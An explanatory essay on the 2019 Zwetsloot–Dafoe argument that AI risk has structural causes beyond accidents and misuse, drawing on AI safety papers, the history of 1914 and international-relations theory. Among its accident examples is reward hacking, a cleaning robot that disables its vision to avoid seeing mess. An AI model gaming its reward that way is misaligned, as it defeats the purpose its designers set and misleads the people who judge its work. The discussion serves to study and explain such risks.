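# The structural view of AI risk: the 2019 argument that accidents and misuse are not enough

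## How was AI risk described before 2019?

Before 2019, most analysts used two categories for the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), accidents and misuse. Remco Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe, who directed a research centre on AI governance at Oxford, proposed the structural perspective as a complement to these categories. They named it in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a 2019 article for the national-security site Lawfare. The perspective explains how AI can lead to harm through the circumstances in which people make decisions. It covers both how AI changes the pressures on individuals, companies and governments, and how existing pressures affect what they do with AI.

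The labels "accident" and "misuse" were both in use by the spring of 2016. In May of that year, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why it planned to fund work on the dangers of advanced AI. He sorted those dangers into "misuse risks", "accident risks" and "other risks". The third group covered harms that might follow from wide use of AI without any particular accident or misuse, such as lost jobs and greater inequality. Karnofsky expected these harms to develop gradually, to be less severe at worst and to be somewhat less neglected, so he thought the organisation would probably focus on the other two groups. Two longer publications then gave accidents and misuse their usual definitions.

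### Accident risk

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), written for machine-learning researchers, Amodei, Olah and colleagues defined an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. They thought that talk of superintelligent machines had made the subject needlessly speculative, and they used an ordinary office robot as their example.

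Suppose a designer trains a robot to move a box across a room using reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to get more of a numerical reward. A vase of water stands in the quickest path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. This happens because the reward formula left out something the designer cared about, even though no part of the robot failed. Adding a penalty for broken vases doesn't help much, because the robot could also damage walls or electrical sockets, and nobody can list everything in advance.

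This is a negative side effect, the first of five research problems in the paper. The second is reward hacking: a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its vision. In both cases the designer has written down the wrong objective. The third problem arises when the objective is right but checking it in every case is impractical. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but it can't ask about every object. The last two problems arise from learning. A robot that experiments with mopping strategies should not try putting a wet mop in a power outlet, and behaviour it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

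Amodei and colleagues discussed technical remedies, which are harder to get right than they sound. To prevent side effects, for example, designers could penalise the robot for any difference between the room's current state and its starting state. But the robot would then have a reason to resist all change, including changes that people make. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. The robot is then no longer penalised for other people's actions, but doing nothing is not always safe, since a robot that suddenly goes passive while carrying a heavy box may do a lot of damage.

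When a system moves from office to factory, the aim is robustness. A robust system performs well under conditions it did not meet in training, or at least detects that it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe described robustness and interpretability as the main goals of people who work on accidents. Amodei and colleagues had listed interpretability only as a related topic. Humans can get some insight into how an interpretable system behaves, which helps engineers anticipate its failures.

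All of this is engineering work. Later writers questioned how much it covers, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) examined three of the five problems in real cases to look for what the categories miss.

### Misuse risk

The second publication, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), came out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors included Dafoe, as well as Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had also co-written the accident paper. The report counts a practice as malicious if someone intends it as an attack on the security of a person, a group or a society. Misuse risk, in the sense that became common, is a little wider and covers harm from anyone who uses AI unethically, with malice as the clearest case.

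The line between misuse and accidents was never entirely clear. When an algorithm treats one group of people unfairly and no one meant it to, Brundage and colleagues call this unintentional misuse, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe call it accidental.

Their best worked example is phishing, the use of trustworthy-looking messages to trick people into giving up information or money. An ordinary phishing email goes to huge numbers of people, hardly any of whom fall for it, and it pays only because sending it costs so little. Spear phishing works much better. The attacker picks a valuable target, finds out who that person's friends and colleagues are, and writes a message that one of them could have sent. That takes skilled labour, so attackers have had to choose between targeting many people with a low success rate and targeting a few with a higher one.

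If AI can do part of the research and writing behind a fraudulent email, more people can attempt this kind of fraud, and they can target many more victims, including people who were previously not worth the trouble. The attacker might not need to speak the victim's language. Work on robustness doesn't protect against this, because the software is not malfunctioning and a more reliable program would write better fraudulent emails.

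Keeping the capability out of the wrong hands might help, but this is difficult because much of AI is dual-use, meaning that the same system can serve good and bad ends. A program that finds weaknesses in software is useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers in sensitive areas should assess the risks of a result before publishing it, which they said was normal in biotechnology. They also asked whether companies could let customers use a powerful system through a central service without revealing its technical details, and whether that would still work once computing power became cheap enough for others to build their own. Another question was whether researchers might share some findings only with organisations that have good security.

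The report left these questions open. Its firm recommendations were mild, such as closer collaboration between policy-makers and technical researchers. It also defended openness in science and warned that firms might cite misuse as an excuse for secrecy whose real purpose was commercial.

### The policy setting in 2018 and early 2019

Governments were still forming their views on AI in 2017 and 2018. Canada announced the first fully funded national strategy in March 2017, and *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018) listed 18 national strategies by November 2018. Nine had funding and specific policies, while the other nine were guiding documents that set out objectives for later. Funding ranged from less than US$25 million in Australia to €1.5 billion in France and nearly US$2 billion in South Korea.

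The national AI strategies were mostly plans for growth. Dutton scored each strategy on eight policy areas and found that scientific research or the industrial use of AI received the most emphasis in 15 of the 18, while social inclusion received the least overall. Zwetsloot (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, a reading list for newcomers, noted that most of the national strategies he knew of had military components. The United States had no coordinated strategy by Dutton's definition, though it funded a great deal of AI research through its military.

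By early 2019, institutions to deal with AI risk had also begun to appear. Canada and France launched an international panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The US Congress created a National Security Commission on AI, and the Pentagon asked one of its senior advisory bodies to draft ethical principles.

Many officials needed a short account of what could go wrong with AI, and the accounts they received emphasised accidents and misuse. One example is *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a primer for policymakers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It describes a robot that knocks over a vase. It also explains that AI systems can be "brittle", performing superbly until the context changes and then failing abruptly, and that an image recogniser may identify a school bus without anyone being able to explain how. CNAS's accompanying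 task force planned to discuss both the safe use of AI in national security and ways to counter its malicious use.

Congressional reports also described AI risk in terms of accidents and misuse. *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018) reported on a series of House subcommittee hearings that had begun in February 2018. The House Oversight Committee's summary of the findings, *Chairman Hurd and Ranking Member Kelly Release New Report on Artificial Intelligence*, included the heading "Malicious Use of AI", under which the two members urged the government to prepare for deliberate harm. In January 2019, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) told legislators that military AI might be unpredictable, which is an accident risk, or "vulnerable to unique forms of manipulation", which is a misuse risk.

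The division of AI risk into accidents and misuse probably spread widely partly because it fitted what governments already knew how to do. To prevent accidents, a ministry can fund safety research and write technical standards, and a strategy built around research already has a budget for that. To prevent misuse, a government has police forces, intelligence agencies and export controls. Each category also gives the government someone to deal with, a careless engineer for accidents and a criminal or hostile state for misuse. And neither gives a minister much reason to doubt that promoting AI quickly is a good idea, because a government can deal with bad systems and bad users without slowing down.

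Accidents and misuse are both agent-centred framings because they focus on one person, firm or system whose different behaviour would have prevented the harm.

### Structure, agency, incentives and externalities

Social scientists have long argued about whether agency or structure explains more of what people do. Agency is a person's capacity to act independently and make free choices. Structure is the set of lasting arrangements, such as laws, prices, institutions and the expected behaviour of everyone else, that limit those choices or make some of them more attractive than others. Few would deny that both matter, and which one explains more can differ from case to case.

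Structure explains most of a traffic jam. In a simple example, 600 people commute along the same road. The drive takes 20 minutes when the road is empty, and each car adds three seconds to every driver's trip. A bus with its own lane always takes an hour. If all 600 people drive, the cars add 30 minutes and the trip takes 50. That is still ten minutes faster than the bus, so everyone drives.

Those ten minutes are an incentive, a feature of the situation that makes one choice more rewarding than another. Each commuter is still free to take the bus, but the incentive makes it quite predictable what most of them will do.

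One driver who delays 599 other people by three seconds each takes about 30 minutes from them in total, three times what the driver gains by not taking the bus. Economists call this an externality, a harm that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. The driver isn't malicious and may never think about the delay, because it falls on strangers in amounts too small to notice.

The commuters would all do better if each of them took the bus one day in three. There would then be 400 cars on the road on any given day, and the drive would take 40 minutes. Over three days each person would spend 140 minutes travelling (two 40-minute drives and a 60-minute bus ride), compared with 150 now. But a commuter who tries this alone loses ten minutes every third day and saves the other drivers only three seconds each. Even if the whole group agreed to take turns, anyone who drove on a bus day would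 get to work 20 minutes sooner.

Appeals to individual drivers are therefore unlikely to reduce traffic, but a toll might. If commuters minded paying it about as much as losing 20 minutes, driving and taking the bus would be equally appealing with 400 cars on the road, and traffic would settle there. The toll changes the incentive for all 600 people at once, without requiring anyone to become a better person or driver.

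The accident literature had already touched on externalities. Amodei and colleagues noted that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, since a side effect that everybody likes is no problem. But their externality came from one robot, whose designer could in principle correct it. In the traffic jam, every car works properly, and no designer or driver can fix the problem alone.

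Brundage and colleagues explicitly excluded from their study any "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups that mean no harm, though they called such threats real and urgent. A year later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that dangers of this kind fit neither the accident framing nor the misuse framing, because the AI may work as intended and nobody need misuse it.

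## What did Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue in February 2019?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their article on 11 February 2019. They thought analysts had described accidents and misuse well, but objected that both framings direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the system that failed or the person who misused it.

This matters because people tend to look for remedies where they have found the cause. Someone who studies only the last step before the harm will propose ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment of the guilty to deter others. But the chain of causes is often much longer. Suppose a delivery drone falls on someone because its software misjudged the wind. Before that, a manager decided how many test flights were enough, a competitor announced a launch date that made the manager hurry, and a legislature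 settled who pays for injuries. Better software might have prevented the accident, but so might a different decision by any of them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried that the governments then drawing up AI policies would consider too few problems and too few solutions.

They also made the stronger claim that a technology can do harm without any faulty system or abuser, by changing the environment and incentives in which people make decisions. Their example was the First World War. On one well-known interpretation, European armies depended on railway schedules that interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This contributed to a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians have disputed this account for decades.

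To find effects of this kind, they suggested asking several questions about a technology:

- Does it make defensive and offensive actions look alike, so that it is harder to tell who is aggressive?
- Does it produce dual-use capabilities that could spread easily?
- Does it leave rivals less sure of what is going on, or more likely to misread each other?
- Does it give people new ways to profit at the public's expense, or to improve a system's performance by making it less safe?
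- Does it make competition appear to be more winner-take-all?

The answer to any of these questions can be worrying even when the technology works perfectly. For the last question, suppose two companies expect to share a market. A company that launches a month late then loses about a month's sales. If they both expect the first to launch to keep nearly all the customers, a month of extra safety testing could cost a company its whole business, so each has a reason to skip it. The word "appear" matters because companies act on what they expect, so they may hurry even if the market would have had room for both.

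### The single-actor test

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that analysts who think about misuse or accidents expect that changing one agent could make a large difference to the risk. For misuse, they imagine a malicious person with different motives or incentives, or without access to the technology. For accidents, they imagine a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Analysts who take the structural perspective instead assume that, in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same.

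This comparison can be called the single-actor test. The robot that breaks a vase passes easily because one designer could prevent the damage with a better reward formula. The traffic jam fails because one commuter switching to the bus makes almost no difference to the others.

Other cases depend on which harm the analyst has in mind. If one fraudster gives up phishing, their would-be victims are safer. But if AI has made phishing cheap and profitable, other people will probably take it up, and the total amount of fraud may hardly change. So phishing can look like a matter of one person's choices if the question is about a particular attack, but a matter of structure if the question is about the level of risk, as it was for Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

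They compared such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. A skier may have started the slide, but if the slope was steep and snowy enough, keeping that skier off the mountain would have achieved little, because another skier or a gust of wind would soon have started it.

The comparison works best when there are many possible triggers. It is weaker with only two or three rivals, because each one's choices strongly affect the others. If one of two racing companies slows down, for example, the other may feel able to slow down too.

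The test is also of little help with actors who can change the rules. A city government, which is ordinarily considered a single actor, could end the traffic jam with a toll. This is consistent with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument, since a toll changes everyone's incentives at once. But it means the solution to a structural problem can depend on one institution, provided it has authority over everyone involved.

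### How AI affects structure, and how structure affects AI

Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that policymakers also needed to ask how AI affects structure and how structure affects AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked whether AI could change political, social and economic conditions in ways that push even competent, well-intentioned decision-makers into harmful or risky choices. They thought writers on nuclear strategy had explained this concern most clearly, by describing how AI might make a country fear for its nuclear weapons and escalate early in a crisis. They saw a similar danger in cyber operations.

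They also gave three economic examples. AI might lead to monopolies if it brings increasing returns to scale, where a company becomes more efficient as it grows and can outcompete smaller rivals. It might displace workers by making it more attractive for employers to spend money on machines than on wages. And it might erode privacy by making personal data easier to collect, distribute and sell. An employer who replaces ten clerks with a program hasn't misused it, and the program hasn't malfunctioned. But if thousands of employers do the same within a few years, they could cause a level of unemployment that none of them chose.

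Karnofsky had already listed lost jobs and inequality among his "other risks" in 2016. Zwetsloot and Dafoe connected such harms to military ones by pointing out that both can arise when the conditions under which people compete change. But they discussed the economic cases only briefly and stated each one conditionally. They also noted that someone could erode privacy or escalate a crisis maliciously, so the same outcome can have different causes.

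Zwetsloot and Dafoe also asked how structure affects AI, and whether existing pressures cause harms that at first look like accidents or misuse. Their main example was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Engineers had switched off an emergency brake, partly because they feared looking worse than competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that better engineering might have helped, but the pressure on the engineers also had to change.

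Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change such pressures by writing regulations and deciding who is liable for harm. Everyone involved knows the rules and accepts them, if grudgingly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the main obstacle at this level was that regulators often lack money and expertise.

The problem is harder between countries, because no authority above them can enforce good rules. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave the example of Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who knew that autonomous weapons could cause serious accidents. Work thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. A government can therefore fully understand the danger of a system and still feel it has to deploy it. More research on robustness would make the system less dangerous, but it would not remove the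 reason for deploying it too soon.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked analysts to "complement" the study of accidents and misuse with a structural perspective. They did not propose a third, separate category of harms. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident that also had structural causes. An investigator may find it useful to ask what went wrong with the vehicle, whether anyone behaved unethically and what incentives the engineers faced.

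Their wording fits this reading. They wrote about a "structural perspective" and risks with "structural causes", and used the phrase "structural risks" only once, near the end. Later writers gave the phrase more weight. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that drew on a talk by Zwetsloot, treats structural risk as a concept in its own right.

### Did railway timetables cause a war?

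The railway example takes up only a few sentences of the article, but it is the only past catastrophe Zwetsloot and Dafoe used to show that a technology can be dangerous while working as intended. How well it supports their point depends on what happened in the summer of 1914.

On 28 June a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary, with German support, gave Serbia an ultimatum that would have been very hard for any independent country to accept. Russia backed Serbia, and France backed Russia. By early August all of these countries and Britain were at war.

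Francis Gavin, in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* (2017), explains how railways might have turned a regional crisis into a general war. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. It planned to send most of its army west, defeat France quickly, and then move the troops east by rail to face Russia, which would need longer to get ready. This could work only if Germany called up its soldiers and carried them to the frontier faster than its enemies did. Each day that Russia prepared while Germany waited made the plan less likely to succeed.

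Germany's plan was an open secret, so the other powers also had reason to hurry. Once mobilisation started, hundreds of thousands of men would be travelling on schedules that were hard to change or reverse, and any neighbour that failed to respond risked defeat. France and Russia were also improving their railways, so a German leader who thought war inevitable might prefer to fight before they had finished.

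The time pressure was real. In a late July warning, since republished as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, told the chancellor that the military situation was becoming "less and less favorable by the day". The British historian A. J. P. Taylor gave the best-known account of the war along these lines in *War by Timetable* (1969), where he wrote that railway timetables had "imposed" the war on the statesmen of Europe.

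One objection is that the timetables were more flexible than the generals admitted. On 1 August the Kaiser asked Moltke to send the army east against Russia alone, and Moltke replied that it was impossible. According to HistoryNet, a popular history site, the German railway staff practised rerouting and rescheduling trains every year, in case part of the network failed or the strategic situation changed. Moltke didn't ask the head of the railway section, Hermann von Staab, whether the army could change direction. Staab later published a book arguing that it could have. If this is right, the plans were less rigid than Moltke believed.

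Other historians argue that the leaders of 1914 knew what they were doing. Holger Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, wrote that perhaps five to ten people in each major country decided on war, knowing it could spread. He found no evidence that they slid into it by accident, and he objected that the idea of a slide makes every government equally guilty and distracts from the people who made the choices. Keir Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, went further, arguing that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe and expected it to be long and bloody. The railway argument depends on leaders fearing that their enemies would move first, but on Lieber's account that fear was not why German leaders attacked.

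Marc Trachtenberg makes a subtler objection in Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), *New Light on 1914?*, a debate among historians and political scientists. He was responding to claims like the one in Barbara Tuchman's popular history of August 1914, that heads of state tried to turn back but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". Trachtenberg thought such claims had always been attractive, partly because they excused political leaders. On 24 and 25 July the Russian government approved preparations that would later allow it to mobilise more quickly. It tried to keep them secret, which suggests that it knew how dangerous they were.

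Trachtenberg accepted much of the railway argument. Germany was under pressure to act before Russian mobilisation went too far, and he thought it largely correct that Russia's general mobilisation on 30 July cut short diplomacy that would normally have led to an agreement. But mobilisation did not interrupt steady diplomatic progress, because there was hardly any serious diplomacy until military preparations made war look likely. For most of July the German government believed that Russia was bluffing. The German chancellor told the Austrians to accept a negotiated settlement only at three in the morning on 30 July, after learning that Russia had mobilised against Austria-Hungary. The military measures that made a settlement urgent also made it harder to reach.

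Two other contributors to the debate, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, blamed Germany more than Trachtenberg did, which leaves even less for the timetables to explain.

Gavin himself concluded that "Railways did not cause World War I" and attributed the war to political tensions such as German ambitions, French hopes of recovering lost provinces and Austrian fear of Serbian nationalism. Europe already had railways and mobilisation plans during the dangerous crises of 1905–06, 1908–09, 1911 and 1912–13, yet none led to a general war. This shows that railways were not enough to cause a war by themselves, but it doesn't prove they were harmless, because they could have raised the risk for years before a war broke out.

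Stephen Van Evera (1984) argued that railways, machine guns and barbed wire had given defenders a growing advantage, while Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would win short and decisive wars. On his account, the danger came from a mistaken belief about what technology had done to warfare. That is still a structural explanation of a kind, since people's expectations of each other are part of the situation they face, but it means that nobody could have predicted the danger from the technology alone.

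If Taylor was wrong, the logic of the structural argument still holds, because the traffic jam is enough to show that a technology can cause harm without failing and without anyone abusing it. But the argument loses its evidence that this effect can be large enough to help start a world war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had no other past case of that size, and they wrote that the plausibility of their nuclear scenario "remains to be seen".

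If Lieber is right, 1914 also fails to illustrate the single-actor test, since one group of leaders in Berlin could have prevented the war by choosing differently. There is some evidence on both sides. The Russian general who ran the army's mobilisation section thought afterwards that war could have been avoided at that point if other men had been in charge. But Herwig noted that the Tsar and the Kaiser each said no to war during the crisis and were talked round by their advisers, so changing one man's mind was not enough.

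Zwetsloot and Dafoe claimed less than Taylor did. They called railways a "contributing factor", a claim that can survive most of these objections. In *The Great Train Race* (1992), a study of railways and Franco-German rivalry, Allan Mitchell found that railways sped up international competition even if they did not lead directly to war. Gavin thought that the hope of a short, decisive war had made leaders more willing to gamble. He also thought that railways had reduced the time for good decisions while Europe had few institutions in which governments could talk to their enemies, or even coordinate with their allies. He suggested that better institutions might not have resolved the underlying conflicts but might have stopped the crisis from becoming a great-power war.

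*The Great War*, an essay in the magazine The National Interest, calls Tuchman's interpretation mistaken but says it was of considerable value during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Its usefulness as a warning is not evidence that it is true. The current balance of opinion among historians is also unlikely to be final, since a survey by the online encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes a century of debate in which no consensus lasted long.

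The political scientist Robert Jervis, who introduced the 2017 debate, put the avalanche question in another form. He taught his students the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Occasionally a student would ask, "Who put the people in this situation?" Jervis thought this a good question to ask about 1914. He wrote that Germany may have acted reasonably for a country surrounded by enemies, but that its own earlier behaviour may have led to the encirclement. The structure that limits leaders' choices in a crisis can be partly the result of what they did in the years before.

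### The recommendations

One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two recommendations was to involve more kinds of experts in AI policy. People working on misuse were learning from fields such as biotechnology, people working on accidents were turning to machine-learning scientists and engineers, and many initiatives included ethicists. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join them, because many of these scholars study how bad outcomes such as war, segregation and climate change can come about even if nobody wants them.

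The dispute over 1914 is a good argument for this recommendation. Someone who knows only the popular version might conclude that the remedy was a more flexible timetable. A historian could point to the secrecy of Russia's preparations, the German belief that Russia was bluffing and the lack of any regular forum for negotiation, and these suggest quite different remedies.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe admitted that social scientists, apart from some economists, had been slow to take an interest in AI, and they thought the supply of social science expertise would have to grow along with the demand for it. Social scientists and technical experts would also have to learn from each other. A political scientist can't judge how an AI system might change a conflict without understanding what the system does, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe expected this to require close collaboration with technical experts.

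Zwetsloot and Dafoe also recommended spending more time on creating or adapting collective norms and institutions for AI. Many efforts to make AI beneficial focused on a single company or country. They thought this appropriate for some problems, such as an accidentally biased algorithm, which the company that made it can fix. But where a situation rewards risky behaviour, a company or country that acts alone may only put itself at a disadvantage. The most effective policy is then often one that changes everyone's behaviour together, and sometimes it is the only one that will work.

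Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed what a treaty or agency would need, without proposing a particular one. The parties must define the problem in roughly the same way, agree on where to draw the line, and have both the technical means to monitor compliance and enough political power to make the threat of punishment credible. Even then, success isn't guaranteed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw these difficulties as a reason to start early, while things were relatively calm, so that governments would not have to argue about how to negotiate in the middle of a crisis.

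One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two precedents for this kind of cooperation was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. This example may illustrate their argument better than the railways do. The chemicals worked as manufacturers intended, they caused damage without being misused, and no country could have solved the problem by giving them up alone.

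Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that competitors can cooperate when they see a danger as shared. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 supports their point. In the middle of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. A country with good defences might think it could strike first and survive retaliation, which would give its rival a reason to build more missiles. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added that such agreements had worked "at least for a while", and the United States withdrew from this one in 2002.

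## How new was the idea, and where did it come from?

Political scientists had spent decades studying how technology can do harm through incentives, and Dafoe had been listing most of the specific dangers in talks and interviews since 2017. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not claim to have discovered the problem. In 2019 they mainly contributed a name for this way of thinking and a scheme that placed it beside accidents and misuse.

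### Sources in political science and sociology

Both authors trained as political scientists, and they use "structure" much as scholars of international relations do. The best-known version of the idea is in Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz argued that governments with very different beliefs end up behaving alike because no authority above them can protect them and each has to look after itself. He compared them to companies in a market, where those that ignore their rivals go out of business. Alexander Wendt objected in 1987 that Waltz treated the structure as fixed, even though states create and maintain it through their actions.

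Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked both how AI affects structure and how structure affects AI. This is closer to Wendt's view than to Waltz's, but they did not take a side in that debate. Waltz and Wendt wanted to explain the behaviour of states in general, while someone trying to make self-driving cars safer only needs to know whether the pressure on the engineers made a difference.

A more specific source is Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Suppose a country that only wants to be left alone buys tanks to repel an invasion. Its neighbour can't read its leaders' minds, and tanks can cross a border in either direction, so the neighbour buys tanks too. Both have spent a lot of money, and neither is safer. Jervis argued that the severity of this problem depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether defensive weapons look different from offensive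 ones. A fortress can't be used to invade, so building one frightens the neighbours much less. He thought technology affects both conditions.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested asking, among other questions, whether a new technology makes defensive and offensive actions look alike, which is almost the same as Jervis's second condition. They also referred to the "cybersecurity dilemma", which applies his reasoning to governments that break into each other's computer networks. But Jervis wrote about states and war, and his article does not discuss why a company might switch off a brake.

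The sociologist Charles Perrow started from accidents, writing *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve there had stuck open, but an indicator light led the operators to think it had closed, so they mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. Perrow argued that nobody could have understood the situation in the time available, though the operators were easy to blame.

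Perrow thought that in some systems, the parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee, and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. He argued that such systems will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful the staff are. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact. He concluded that society should give up some of these technologies, including nuclear power.

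In the research agenda *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) applied Perrow's idea to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs made 20,000 erroneous trades and the US stock market suddenly lost about a trillion dollars in value. The fall was too fast for people to react in time, but automatic safety mechanisms stopped it.

On Perrow's account, Three Mile Island fails the single-actor test because better operators would not have made such plants safe. But the structure he meant is mostly inside the plant, so even a power company with no competitors could have a normal accident. For Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the risk usually comes from relations between rivals and can arise even if every machine works.

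### Dafoe on competition and technology

In 2015 Dafoe published an article on technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and societies have to adapt to it. Scholars mostly used the term as a criticism, and usually replied that people shape technology through choices that could have gone differently. Dafoe thought both sides could be right, depending on the scale at which one studies history. A historian who studies one laboratory for five years will find plenty of choices, while one who compares many countries over two centuries may find that they all ended up with much the same railways, rifles and power stations.

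He proposed military and economic competition as the reason. Countries and companies can choose which technologies to adopt, but those that reject a powerful one tend to lose ground to those that adopt it. Some then change their minds and others disappear, so the technology spreads. Japan's rulers, for example, let gun-making decline during more than two centuries of near-isolation, when they faced no serious foreign enemy. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed within a few decades.

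*Technological Change and the International System*, a study of the past two hundred years, provides some evidence for this mechanism. It looked at how quickly states adopted new technologies, most of which came from abroad. The usual explanations look at conditions inside each country, but the study found that competition between states matters, because leaders who fear attack or coercion are more willing to enact policies that speed adoption. This supports the part of Dafoe's argument about speed, but doesn't show that competition determines which technologies the world ends up with.

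The 2015 article is the most direct source for the question of how structure affects decisions about technology, but it was an argument about how history works, not about AI risk. Dafoe returned to the subject in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024, with Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel), which is about how competitive pressure and technology shape the internal structure of states.

### What Dafoe said about AI in 2017 and 2018

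At a 2017 conference for effective altruists in Boston, Dafoe described a conjecture about making an advanced AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. This might be quite easy if they had enough time to test the finished system, much as companies test a drug before selling it, and almost impossible if they didn't. If the conjecture is right, he said, people should ask whether developers have "the incentives and the time" to run the tests. Dafoe was already treating a safety problem as partly a structural one.

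Dafoe made the point more bluntly in *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides for machine-learning researchers. One slide, titled "Corner-Cutting", contains only a picture and a quotation from Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company DeepMind. In January 2017 Hassabis had warned of a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers would neglect safety to save time. He thought this would be especially hard to prevent between national governments.

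In the appendix to the slides, Dafoe considered what would make the pressure stronger or weaker. He guessed that safety might add anything from 10 to 1,000 per cent to the money, time, computing power or talent needed to develop an advanced system. If a project takes two years, a 10 per cent delay is about ten weeks, which a leading company might be able to accept without losing its lead. A 100 per cent delay is another two years, and few companies have a lead that long.

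Cost was only one of the factors he listed. Another was whether engineers can do the safety work while they build the system or have to wait until the end, when a delay hurts most. If a developer can't prove to others that its system is safe, rivals have little reason to trust its promise to be careful. Developers also need to agree on what "safe" means. And a developer has a good reason to prevent an accident that would harm only itself, but less reason if the damage would spread around the world. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left all of this out of their short article, where they say that competition can lead people to take risks with safety but don't explain when the effect will be large.

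In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, a May 2018 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris 2018), Dafoe responded to people who thought dangerous AI was many decades away. He said "extreme systemic risks" could emerge even if scientists stopped improving their algorithms and only collected more data and built more sensors and computers. He gave four examples: mass unemployment and inequality, a world economy with a few giant AI companies, surveillance and control of citizens, and a less stable nuclear balance. Nine months later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe used almost the same examples to illustrate AI's effects on structure.

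Dafoe also talked about how little it takes to start an arms race. News organisations around the world had reported Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. According to Dafoe, Putin seems to have made it off the cuff while commenting on children's science projects on a television programme, and he added that Russia would share its AI with other countries. But governments can't safely ignore such a remark, because if one government thinks another regards AI as decisive, it has to worry about what the other will do, even if it thinks the belief is mistaken. In the 2019 article, Zwetsloot and Dafoe likewise warned about technologies that make competition "appear" to be winner-take-all.

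By the time he released the research agenda in August 2018, after a first draft in July 2017, Dafoe had most of the theory as well. Dafoe named four sources of catastrophic risk:

- AI could help dictators keep power permanently.
- It could lead great powers into a nuclear war, either deliberately or by accident.
- Companies or countries could build superhuman systems that do not share human values, which he thought much more likely if they were racing.
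- Competition could gradually wear away whatever people value but can't afford to protect, which he called "value erosion".

He described all four as externalities, because the people they harm are not the ones responsible for them. He also wrote that political institutions and the technology shape each other, and that the right institutions might remove these risks almost entirely.

Most of the 2019 argument is here, but Dafoe arranged it differently. He sorted the risks by outcome, and one outcome can have several causes. A nuclear war might start because a warning system fails, because someone wants one, or because both sides are afraid to wait. In the 2019 article with Zwetsloot he sorted risks by cause, and only then does it become clear that "accidents and misuse" leaves out causes like the third.

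### Similar work by other people

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, published *Technology Roulette* in June 2018. He warned that armed forces competing for technological superiority will adopt complex systems that they don't fully understand or control, and that the consequences could cross borders, for example if a rival's pathogen escapes or its software malfunctions. He therefore wanted adversaries to plan together for such events. *AI Governance*, Dafoe's 2022 handbook chapter, quoted Danzig's observation that even Pentagon officials who want a human to stay in control admit that this is impossible when a weapon must respond instantly.

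Like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, Danzig thought that competent officials can knowingly accept dangerous technology because of their rivals, and he favoured collective remedies. But he mostly feared loss of control, so his report is essentially about why accidents happen. It doesn't cover a case like the railways, where the technology did what its operators wanted.

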